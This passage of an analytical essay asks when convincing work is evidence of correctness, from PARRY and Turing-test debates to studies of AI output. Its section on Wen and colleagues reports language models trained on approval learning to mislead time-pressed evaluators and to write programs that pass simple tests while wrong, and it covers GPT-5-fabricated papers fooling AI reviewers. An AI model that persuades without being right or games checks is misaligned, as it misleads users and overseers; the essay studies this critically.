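The researchers learned more when they asked about particular features of the replies. They sent pairs of transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asked each to rate every reply on four of twelve dimensions. About 40 psychiatrists rated each dimension.

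PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on failure to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness. The patients scored higher on delusions, with an average of 3.06 against 1.51. PARRY and the patients did not differ significantly on the other five dimensions, which were fear, depression, mania, organic brain syndrome (signs of physical damage to the brain) and ideas of reference (a belief that unrelated events are about oneself). For depression and mania this means little, because the psychiatrists agreed too poorly with one another for their ratings to be informative.

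PARRY was more suspicious than the patients and had fewer delusions, and it often failed to understand the interviewer. None of this had shown up when the experts only had to say which transcript came from the program.

RANDOM-PARRY went through the same procedure on four of the dimensions. The table shows by how many points each program's average rating exceeded the patients' average in the same comparison.

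| Dimension | PARRY | RANDOM-PARRY | Did the two programs' ratings differ significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to understand language | 1.5 | 2.3 | no |
| Thought disorder | 1.5 | 3.0 | yes |
| Bizarreness | 1.2 | 2.5 | yes |
| Organic brain syndrome | 0.3 | 0.3 | no |

Colby and Hilf concluded that PARRY fell between the random version and the patients and performed significantly better than the random version. This is true of thought disorder and bizarreness. On understanding language, both programs scored clearly worse than the patients, but PARRY did not score significantly better than the random version, even though a program that ignores the question ought to do worst on this measure.

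Colby's later account made PARRY look closer to the patients than it was. Colby reported average thought disorder ratings of 5.94 for the random version (RANDOM-PARRY), 3.78 for PARRY and 2.99 for the patients, a gap of about 0.8 points between PARRY and the patients. But the 2.99 came from psychiatrists who had compared patients with RANDOM-PARRY. Those who had compared patients with PARRY gave the patients an average of 2.29, so the gap was about 1.5 points.

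The researchers decided that the human-or-machine question was too coarse and insensitive. They had never expected much from it, and said they had asked it to satisfy the curiosity of colleagues in artificial intelligence. They wanted to know how to improve PARRY, which they could learn from ratings but not from a score near 50%. Colby reported that a second version of the program scored 5.48 for understanding language, on a scale where higher was better, compared with 5.25 for an earlier version and 7.42 for patients. The improvement was statistically significant but closed only about a tenth of the gap with patients.

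Rating PARRY against patients still measures resemblance. If PARRY had become exactly as bizarre as the patients, it would have been a better imitation, but that would not have shown that its mechanism was right.

### The silent typewriter

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, answered PARRY with a satire that presents a silent typewriter as a model of autism. A child with autism who does not speak gives an interviewer no replies, and neither does the typewriter. The transcripts are the same, so the total variation distance between them is 0. By Colby and Hilf's premise, the typewriter is a successful simulation, and a description of how it works should explain autism.

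The satire is unfair to PARRY in one respect, since PARRY had to produce sentences and the typewriter doesn't have to produce anything. But it does show the weak point in the premise, which is that very different mechanisms can produce the same transcript. This is easier when the transcript contains less.

Colby agreed with a similar objection, that behaving like a paranoid patient does not mean having the same mechanisms, and called it a truism. In Colby's view, researchers who cannot observe a mechanism have to guess at it by analogy, and further tests can make the guess more or less plausible. This is a reasonable view of how science works, but it means that a pass no longer establishes an explanation. The explanation is only a candidate, along with every other mechanism that would produce the same transcripts.

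Critics also said that PARRY looked paranoid only because its stored replies sounded paranoid, and that it would do so even if the theory behind it was wrong. Colby took this criticism seriously and answered it with RANDOM-PARRY, which chose among the replies at random. If the replies alone were enough, this should have worked as well as the original, but the ratings for thought disorder show that it did not.

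That answer is good but limited. It relies entirely on the ratings, because choosing replies at random worked just as well on the human-or-machine question. It also shows only that PARRY's rules for choosing replies did something useful. Other rules that matched replies to questions might have done equally well without any theory of paranoia.

Colby had a better answer to the typewriter, although he offered it in reply to a different criticism. According to the theory behind PARRY, paranoid thinking is a way of heading off humiliation, so someone who became less sensitive to humiliation should depend less on paranoid strategies. Therapists could try to reduce that sensitivity in patients and see whether they improved. The result would not depend on whether anyone had ever mistaken PARRY for a person. Therapists could not derive a treatment to try from a silent typewriter. Colby proposed the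 treatment but reported no trial of it, which would have been the most useful test of the theory.

### Turing-style tests of other simulations

*Validation* notes that people had often suggested using Turing's test to validate simulations before Colby's group did so, and cites the psychologist Robert Abelson, writing in 1968. Simulation specialists later adopted the idea for models of systems such as factories and queues, asking people who know the real system to try to tell its records from the simulation's. Robert Sargent lists this as one validation technique among many, and Lee Schruben worked out statistical methods for analysing the results.

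This is a more modest use than Colby and Hilf's original premise. For a simulation, resembling the real system is part of being valid, so expert judgements of resemblance are relevant in a way they aren't for a proof. How useful they are depends on what the simulation is for. Colby and Hilf noted that if PARRY were only a training device, testing how well it taught would be enough. Colby did suggest that medical students could practise on it before interviewing patients. A student might learn something from PARRY even if its theory of paranoia was wrong.

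Suppose a hospital builds a simulation of its emergency department and shows the nurses a mixture of real and simulated daily logs. The nurses might pick out the simulated ones because no patient in them ever gives up and goes home, in which case the modellers would have found a fault and would know how to fix it. If the nurses couldn't pick them out, but could pick out logs from a deliberately bad simulation, the hospital would have some reason to trust the model for ordinary days. But the hospital probably wanted the model to find out what would happen if it added a second admissions desk, and the nurses have never seen a log from a day with two desks.

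## When a human-like appearance is evidence of correctness

A human-like appearance is good evidence that work is correct if incorrect work rarely looks human. In the PARRY experiments it provided almost no evidence, because random replies passed about as often as PARRY's. Defenders of Turing's test could reply that this test was easy because nobody was trying to expose the program, and that a machine could hardly pass a demanding test without having the ability being tested.

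### The case for trusting a pass

In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) argued that people underestimate the difficulty of Turing's test by orders of magnitude. In *Turing Tests*, a message to an AI mailing list, Firschein (1986) summarised the essay's two conclusions: the unrestricted test is plenty strong if people use it well, and weakened versions of it are everywhere.

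The unrestricted test is hard because the judge can ask about anything and follow up every answer. Turing compared this to an oral examination, which shows whether candidates understand a subject or have learnt it "parrot fashion", as Rapaport (2026) recounts in *Has AI Succeeded?*. In one of Turing's imaginary exchanges, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. Somebody who had only memorised the poem would probably have no answer. Similarly, a student could recite the proof about injections perfectly but be unable to say where it uses the assumption.

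In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1992) argued that people cannot observe another person's mind, so they infer it from what the person does. If a pen pal's letters are enough for that inference, it is arbitrary to ask for more from a machine whose letters are just as good. But the machine would have to be indistinguishable from a person to any judge, for a lifetime. Harnad saw no scientific interest in fooling some judges some of the time.

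People judge competence in much the same way. Clients can't inspect an accountant's grasp of tax law, so they judge it by how the work turns out. Over twenty years, the tax office will have checked some of that work, and the client will have heard about any mistakes it found. Mistakes are much less likely to show up in a five-minute conversation.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) defends the test on the grounds that a machine qualifies to take it only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Turing said in 1951 that arranging a machine's education to produce an intended structure would be cheating, almost like putting a man inside it. On this account, Joseph Weizenbaum departed from Turing's question when he used ELIZA to ask how easily a simple program could mislead people.

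The forum post *The Flawed Turing Test* argues that passing the Turing test would be strong evidence of intelligence if engineers had built the machine for another purpose, such as tracking rats. A pass is much weaker evidence if they built the machine to pass, because they could prepare it for the questions. Even that preparation often failed in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, fairly obvious questions easily exposed a decade of entries.

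Gonçalves accepts that language models can now pass the Turing test, but that is debatable under this condition. Developers train the models to continue human text, which is close to training them for the test, and a persona meant to make GPT-4.5 seem human helped it convince judges 73% of the time.

These are arguments about intelligence, and intelligent people make mistakes. To justify trust in a machine's work, they would have to establish that invalid work rarely passes. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how strong such a guarantee could be. Suppose a machine can correctly answer fewer than half of all possible questions. If a judge asks it *k* questions chosen at random, the probability that it answers more than three quarters of them correctly is below e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for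 1,000.

The calculation requires the judge to verify every answer. A judge who can only tell whether answers sound right can conclude, with the same tiny risk of error, only that the machine's answers usually sound right.

Shieber was responding to the philosopher Ned Block, who had imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could type in an hour's conversation, modelled on the replies of a fictional Aunt Bertha. Passing by looking up replies is a much bigger problem for a test of intelligence than for a test of correctness, because Aunt Bertha's right answers are still right when they come from a table. But the table also contains her wrong answers, and a judge who can't check them would accept those too.

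### Why the denominator decides

Dennett, in *Turing’s Brainchild*, compared the Turing test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns unreliable judgements into indisputable results. The net works because it hardly ever moves in that way when the ball has missed. Whether a convincing appearance works as well depends on a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = Pr(convincing | valid) / Pr(convincing | invalid).

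The likelihood ratio is the probability that valid work convinces its readers divided by the probability that invalid work does. By Bayes's theorem, readers who find a piece of work convincing should multiply their earlier odds that it is valid by this ratio.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that the ratio depends almost entirely on its denominator, which is how often invalid work convinces. Valid work usually convinces, so the numerator is already close to 1. Raising it from 90% to 100% increases the ratio by only a ninth, while reducing the denominator from 50% to 1% multiplies the ratio by fifty. They acknowledge that the numerator matters more when a test is so strict that it rejects a lot of valid work. But even if an examiner fails half the good candidates, a pass is strong evidence as long as only one bad candidate in a hundred gets through.

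Successes alone provide no information about the ratio's denominator. Someone who has read a hundred convincing, correct proofs still doesn't know how often a wrong proof would have been convincing. Measuring that requires a negative control like RANDOM-PARRY, which gave a ratio near 1.

Without such a test, people have to guess the denominator, and they may guess far too low. Most of the millions of pictures a computer could produce would look like static, but an image generator hardly ever produces those. People who count them anyway think it very unlikely that a sharp, detailed picture would look right by luck. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the resulting overestimate of the ratio phantom evidence. In their running example, an observer thinks an invalid output has a one-in-a-million chance of being convincing, when the chance is one in 50. If valid outputs are convincing 90% of the time,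 the observer believes the ratio is 900,000 when it is 45.

### Images reconstructed from brain activity

The main example is research that tries to reconstruct what a person is looking at from a recording of their brain activity. A decoder predicts features of the image from the recording, and an image generator turns those features into a picture. The reconstruction is valid if its content comes from the brain activity and is more specific than the image's general category. If the decoder identifies only the category "aeroplane", the generator can still add windows and clouds and produce a realistic picture of an aeroplane the person never saw.

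Suppose a reconstruction passes a test if it looks realistic. Kamitani and Shirakawa assume, for illustration, that 95% of valid reconstructions and 90% of invalid ones would pass, because the generator makes both kinds look real. Now suppose a reconstruction passes only if it can be used to pick out the true image from 100 candidates. They assume that 90% of valid reconstructions would pass this test, but only 1% of invalid ones, by luck. The table applies both tests to 1,000 reconstructions, 300 of them valid.

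| | Looks realistic | Picks out the true image from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reconstructions that pass | 285 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Invalid reconstructions that pass | 630 of 700 | 7 of 700 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.95/0.90, about 1.06 | 0.90/0.01 = 90 |
| Share of passes that are valid | 285 of 915, about 31% | 270 of 277, about 97% |

Before either test, a reconstruction has a 30% chance of being valid. That chance rises to 31% if it looks realistic and to 97% if it can be used to pick out the true image, even though slightly fewer valid reconstructions pass the second test.

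The 1% figure depends on what the other 99 images show. Suppose the person saw an aeroplane, and ten of the 100 candidates are aeroplanes. A decoder that recognises only the category would pick the right image one time in ten. The ratio would drop to 9, and a pass would raise a probability of 30% to only 79%. If only one candidate were an aeroplane, that decoder would pick it every time, so a pass would not be evidence that a decoder recognises anything beyond the category.

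Comparisons between images can also be misleading. In a reanalysis of another group's method, Kamitani, Shirakawa and their colleagues examined pictures reconstructed only from CLIP features, a numerical description of an image's content. The pictures differed substantially from the originals, but a comparison of CLIP features matched them to the right one of two images about 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A comparison of pixels did little better than guessing. The reconstruction method makes each picture fit the CLIP features, so a good match on those features is weak evidence that the picture resembles the original.

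### Where convincing invalid work comes from

Invalid work can become more convincing at several points, starting with training. Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote. The correct and incorrect versions of a proof share most of their sentences, so a model can learn to write those sentences without getting the proof right. It can get facts wrong in the same way. When Rapaport searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, an AI-generated summary described him as an actor, comedian and associate professor of science and technology policy. The professor is a different David Alan Grier, but nothing in the wording showed that the summary had combined two people.

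Developers then usually train the model towards answers that people prefer. This can remove the errors that people notice and leave the ones they don't. Suppose a model gets 100 answers in 1,000 wrong, and half of those look wrong while the other half are convincing. If training removes 40 of the errors that look wrong, 60 errors remain, of which 50 are convincing. The model has become more reliable, but the share of its wrong answers that are convincing has risen from 50% to 83%.

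Choosing the best of many outputs further raises the chance that invalid work will be convincing. In the earlier example, a single invalid output has a one-in-50 chance of being convincing. If a researcher generates 20 independent outputs, all invalid, and shows only the most convincing, the chance that it convinces is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. With 35 outputs, it is about 50%. With 20, the likelihood ratio is at most about 3, even if valid work always convinces. A reader who was 30% confident that the work was valid should become at most 56% confident, whereas a single output with a ratio of 45 would have justified 95%. As Kamitani and Shirakawa point out, researchers were picking their best results long before generative AI, but producing more to pick from now takes almost no effort.

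Answers can also leak. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to unconscious movements of the person asking. The taps were often correct, but the conclusion that the horse could calculate was invalid. A language model's exam results can mislead in the same way if the questions and answers were in its training data. Even a small leak matters when a test is otherwise strict. If one in ten of the 100-image tests had leaked, an invalid system would pass about 11% of them instead of 1%, and the ratio would fall from 90 to about 8.

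### What polishing cannot add

Better prose or sharper figures can make work more convincing, but they add no information about whether it is valid. Suppose a photograph of a car's number plate is so blurred that one digit could equally well be a 3 or an 8, and an AI tool sharpens it to show a crisp 8. The tool used only the blurred image, so it would have been just as likely to produce an 8 if the real digit were a 3. The likelihood ratio for the crisp 8 is therefore 1. The sharpened picture is also more misleading than the original because it no longer shows that the digit is uncertain.

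This is a case of a general rule, the data-processing inequality. If the truth can affect the finished work only through some original record, the finished work can't contain more information about the truth than the record does:

*I*(truth; finished work) ≤ *I*(truth; record).

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Kamitani and Shirakawa apply the rule to everything researchers do to their data after recording them. The rule also covers asking a language model to grade the output, if the model has no other information to base its grade on.

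Editing can still reveal information that bad presentation would hide. A clear rewrite doesn't make a muddled proof valid, but it may help a reader find the faulty step. Checking an outside source, such as the car's registration, can also add new information, but this is different from polishing the text.

A proof differs from the photograph because its validity depends only on what is on the page. A language model that is good at mathematics can find a faulty step from the text alone, so its judgment may be strong evidence of whether the proof is valid. But the model has to follow the argument, not just respond to how it reads.

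More examples from the same source add less evidence than independent examples would, because one weakness can affect all of them. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's simple model, *n* results with pairwise correlation *ϱ* are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ϱ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 results are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and 1,000 to about 10.

### Better models, detectors and Bayes's theorem

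AI systems keep improving, and a convincing answer is right more often than it used to be. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that appearance will come to track correctness only if something in the training links the two. If developers train a model against a judge that scores only appearance, the model learns to satisfy that judge, and in the limit its invalid outputs are as convincing as its valid ones. A check that invalid outputs can't pass, such as a formal proof checker, can provide the link.

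Developers train models on answers that they can check, which should reduce errors but does not necessarily make the remaining errors less convincing. Suppose half of an old model's answers are valid, and readers find 95% of the valid answers and 40% of the invalid ones convincing. A convincing answer then has a 70% chance of being valid, compared with 50% for the model's answers overall. Now suppose 95% of a new model's answers are valid. Readers still find 95% of the valid answers convincing, but the errors are so subtle that they also find 90% of the invalid ones convincing. A convincing answer from this model has a 95.3% chance of being valid, compared with 95% for its answers overall. Readers are right to trust the new model much more, but almost entirely because of its track record, which somebody had to establish by checking answers.

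Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't solve the problem either, because it identifies a text's provenance rather than its correctness. A perfect detector would flag a machine's correct proof and let through a professor's wrong one. Real detectors also make mistakes, and Kamitani and Shirakawa note that paraphrasing a text makes them substantially less accurate. Provenance is still useful to editors who know that machine-written submissions to their journal are wrong more often than others, because they can treat such a submission as less likely to be correct before they read it. But they can know this only if they have checked many submissions of both kinds for errors.

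Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the mathematics is Bayes's theorem and isn't new. Their contribution is to identify the denominator as the part that generative AI damages, which tells researchers what to measure. The denominator is harder to measure than the formula suggests, because invalid work varies. If readers accept 5% of proofs with crude errors and 80% of proofs with subtle ones, the denominator could be anywhere between 5% and 80%, depending on which errors the machine makes. A likelihood ratio from an experiment with crude errors could therefore be badly wrong for a machine that makes subtle ones.

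### When appearance is still good evidence

Appearance is good evidence of correctness when a convincing fake would be harder to produce than the real thing. Suppose a roofer mends a chimney while the owner is abroad, and sends a photograph. Thirty years ago, the easiest way to get a photograph of that chimney in good repair was usually to repair it. An image generator can now make one from a picture of the damage, so the photograph is much weaker evidence, though heavy rain still tests the repair just as well. Elaborate academic prose seems to have lost its value as evidence in a similar way.

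Appearance is also good evidence when judges can check the work they are shown. A completed sudoku may look right at a glance and be wrong, but anyone willing to check the rows, columns and boxes can tell whether it is correct.

This is also where Dennett's argument is most plausible. Rapaport reports that Dennett later distinguished friendly conversation with a machine from aggressive probing. Rapaport calls judges credulous if they accept a machine as intelligent after an ordinary chat, and thinks much of the public already treats language models this way. People who know the subject and probe aggressively could well expose most invalid work, because they can check the answers. For example, an examiner who understands injective functions can ask why *y* = *z* and will notice if the reply is nonsense.

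## Experiments with convincing but wrong work

To measure how often invalid work convinces people, an experimenter needs work that somebody has already checked and readers who don't know the result of the check. Researchers have done this with medical advice, reading questions, computer programs, research papers and proofs. Readers usually accepted a large share of the wrong items, though mathematicians reading proofs caught many errors.

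### Medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients. (The journal NEJM AI later published the study as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025).) Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes" worth three points, "maybe" two and "no" one. The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points formed a high-accuracy group, and the other 44% formed a low-accuracy group.

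Members of the public then read ten questions each, with answers drawn from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy ones by AI and 30 low-accuracy ones by AI. Of these readers, 98 guessed who had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, so GPT-3 passed the indistinguishability test. Another 96 readers, who did not know the source, judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, along with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'.

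Readers accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, so as a test of accuracy, a reader's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 1.09. If these rates had held across all 150 questions, an accepted AI answer would have had a 58% chance of being highly accurate, compared with 56% for AI answers in general. A rejection was more informative, since a rejected answer would have had only a 33% chance of being highly accurate. But readers rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy answers, so their judgment gave them little protection.

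Some of the answers labelled "low accuracy" were probably doubtful or incomplete rather than wrong, since the label covered answers that received three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes". The four physicians who graded them also knew that a machine had written them. Three of the four later graded the doctors' answers too, and gave the AI answers significantly lower marks for accuracy. But six other physicians, who graded both sets without knowing the source, found no significant difference.

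This makes the comparison with doctors hard to interpret. The doctors' answers may have had about as many faults as GPT-3's. Readers also found them harder to follow, rating their own understanding at 3.97 out of 5 for doctors' answers and about 4.5 for both kinds of AI answer. One doctor's advice on taping fingers, for example, is full of typing errors. The comparison between GPT-3's better and worse answers is sounder, because the same physicians graded both under the same conditions.

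When readers guessed the source of a doctor's answer, their confidence averaged 3.94 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) similarly found in an experiment that people were about equally confident in their assessments of sound and fallacious arguments.

GPT-3 is an old model, so we can't assume that 44% of a late-2026 model's medical answers would have low accuracy. The 87% is harder to predict because it depends on how convincing the remaining errors are, and newer models write better.

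### Three minutes to decide

Readers who are short of time may do much worse, especially if developers have trained the model to win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One chose between two possible answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The other model wrote computer programs. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

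The researchers then trained the models to score well on an automatic stand-in for human approval. For the stories, they tried two stand-ins, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on which chatbot replies people generally prefer. For programs, it was whether the program passed the problem's two simplest tests. Evaluators assessed work from before and after training without knowing which was which.

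| Task and stand-in for approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct barely more often after training than before. With the first stand-in, the evaluators' error rate in judging story answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

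This can happen even when readers do some checking, as the students' tests show. Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some incorrect programs passed all three to five tests a student wrote. Students tend to write simple tests, and the training had rewarded programs for passing them. The programs also became harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their tests.

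Later work has undermined the claim that ordinary training causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories off so early that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The scoring model never saw the stories. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer and would have received no extra reward for it, but it could still learn to sound persuasive.

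Chandna and colleagues repaired the version that used general preferences and switched to a newer base model that could take in the whole story. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72% as the approval score rose, so the more convincing work was also more accurate. When they cut the stories off again, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the score rose. The missing text explains why the original model learned so little, but it may not be the only reason for the original result.

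*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They defended the setup as realistic because people in a hurry can't check every answer against a long text. That is true of many readers, but it justifies the training less well, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try to let the model see the story.

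Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people, so the figures in the table are still evidence about readers. These figures suggest that people with only a few minutes are easily misled by a model that has learned to persuade and has no way of being right. They provide little evidence about models that developers train mostly on checkable answers, as is now common. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong.

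Everyone in this experiment had the same amount of time, so it can't show how much more time would have helped. But the official answers to the story questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, and most of those people presumably got them right.

### Ideas that experts liked

A reader with unlimited time to study a research proposal still lacks the most important evidence, which is what happens when somebody tries it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) started with ideas for research on language technology, some by human experts and some by a program based on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, experts had read the written ideas without knowing their source and scored the AI's higher.

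For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random within topics they had chosen. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method, and they spent 103 hours on average before writing a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, again without knowing whether each idea came from a human or an AI, read the papers and the code, spending about 50 minutes on each review. The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

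| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. Reviewers may judge a finished paper more severely than a plan, but this would have affected both kinds of idea. The difference between the two declines is therefore a better test, and for effectiveness it was 1.8 points.

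The final scores don't show that the AI's ideas were worse than the human ones. Si and colleagues found no significant difference when they counted each project once. Human ideas score significantly higher on most measures if every review counts as a separate observation, but each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project aren't independent. The people working on AI ideas also spent fewer hours on them, 94 on average compared with 113, although reviewers rated code quality and faithfulness to the idea about equally in both groups.

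Experts who read the plans had expected the AI's ideas to work better than the human ones, but the AI's ideas did not. Scores given before and after the ideas were carried out were mostly only weakly related, for both human and AI ideas. Reading the plans more carefully would not have solved this, because the experiments supplied information that the plans did not contain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a late-2026 model might well propose ideas that hold up better, but someone would have to carry them out to find out.

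*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI-assisted research up to June 2026 and found that, at every stage, AI systems could produce plausible ideas, code and manuscripts faster than they could establish that these were correct. One system wrote complete papers for about $15 each, and another produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Code could run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm. The survey's evidence on ideas includes the experiment by Si and colleagues, so the two findings aren't independent.

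### Papers about experiments that nobody ran

Readers of a finished paper usually have to trust that the experiments took place. In 2023, Catherine Gao and colleagues asked reviewers to pick out abstracts that ChatGPT had written. According to Kamitani and Shirakawa, the reviewers mistook 32% of the generated abstracts for genuine, while detection software identified them with high accuracy. The reviewers were judging provenance, but identifying an abstract as generated also showed that it was invalid, because there was no study behind it. They did better than the public did with GPT-3's medical answers, though they faced an early version of ChatGPT.

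Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write whole machine-learning papers with invented data, tables and figures. Each paper used one or more of five tricks, such as claiming huge improvements, choosing weak methods for comparison, or hiding a gap in a proof. Three AI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers. The researchers set the pass mark by having the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and choosing the mark that best matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%.

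At that mark, the AI reviewers accepted 67% of the papers that claimed huge improvements, 52% of those that used every trick, and 32% of those that relied on weak comparisons. They accepted about 32% of real submissions. Because the first two kinds of fabricated paper passed more often than real submissions, an acceptance could count against a paper if such fabrications were common. With a slightly lower pass mark, the reviewers accepted 82% of the papers that claimed huge improvements.

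Reviewers sometimes flagged a paper for integrity concerns but still scored it high enough for acceptance. Among papers that used every trick, o3 flagged about half and gave 30% of those an acceptance-level score. o4-mini gave an acceptance-level score to every paper it flagged, but it flagged only a handful.

Telling the models to look only for fabrication hardly helped. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones, so a fabricated paper was about 1.2 times as likely to be flagged as a real one. When o3 also had to write a review, it did better, flagging 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, a ratio of 1.8. The other two models did at most slightly better than guessing.

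The study had no human reviewers, so it is not evidence that people would accept these papers. The three AI reviewers are much less capable than the models of late 2026, which may detect more inconsistencies. But even those models couldn't tell from a consistent text whether anyone had run the experiment.

### Invented references

Invented references are much easier to expose, since anyone can look them up, but reviewers still miss them. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, searched 4,841 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025, and its staff checked the references that the software flagged. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that they found 100 references that were probably invented, in 53 papers (about 1% of those searched). Three to five expert reviewers had read each of the 53 papers.

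Other fields have the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education from 2025 and 2026. At one 2026 conference, 2.3% of the papers had at least one. Most of the references that looked suspicious in this study were real but had mistakes in the details, which is a reason not to trust automatic searches too much.

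Reviewers probably miss invented references because they don't look them up, and a reference with plausible authors, a plausible title and a real journal gives them no reason to. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers to questions about research papers. Only one set out to check whether the citations were correct, and the others found wrong ones by accident.

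These counts don't show what share of invented references reviewers catch, because they cover only papers that the conferences published. Reviewers may have rejected many others for this fault. To measure the rate, somebody would have to plant invented references in submissions and count how many reviewers report them. An invented reference doesn't make a paper's conclusion false, although it does show that the authors failed to check something easy.

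The counts were still rising as of early 2026, but the problem may shrink because newer models with a search engine can look up references before citing them.

### Flawed proofs

A proof is a fairer test of readers because everything that decides its validity is on the page. Errors in a proof can still be hard to spot. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that one false claim in the middle of a proof can make the whole argument fail with no visible sign, even though the later steps are valid in themselves.

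AI checkers have missed such errors even recently. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Readers had little time to go through all 722, so probably many more than seventeen have faults. OSVerify is a system in which one AI agent proposes errors and another checks whether they are real. In each of a set of eleven OpenAI preprints, it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked.

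In another case, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked a number-theory manuscript in twelve rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error, although it ran on an older model. Liu belongs to the group that works on OSVerify and presumably chose examples that show it at its best. Still, one missed error is enough to show that twelve clean reports from strong models don't guarantee a correct proof.

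*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites tests in which some earlier AI judges gave almost full marks to false derivations. It also cites a 2025 test in which researchers asked models to prove false theorems, and the best model produced a confident "proof" about 29% of the time. Newer models may well do better on both tasks.

Human experts have a better record with proofs, at least when they take the time. The main evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems from their own research that have no published solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers did not grade the first set, in February 2026. But *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) reports that mathematicians found many of the AI solutions defective. For the next set, in June, two or three mathematicians refereed each proof without knowing which system had written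 it.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used these referees' reports to build a test for AI checkers. It excluded one system, whose proofs were full of errors, and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 remaining proofs, 3 were correct and 13 contained a total of 24 errors. So experts can find errors in research-level proofs and agree on what they are.

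The same numbers also show the limits of relying on a single expert. The three remaining systems had produced about 30 proofs, so the referees apparently disagreed in some way about nearly half. The collection can't show what share of errors the referees caught, because it would not include an error that every referee missed.

The effect of expertise on catching errors remains uncertain, because no study here gave experts and lay readers the same material and the same amount of time. Mathematicians did much better with these proofs than lay readers did with medical answers, but they also had more time and could check every step on the page. The experts who failed to spot invented references were also well trained.

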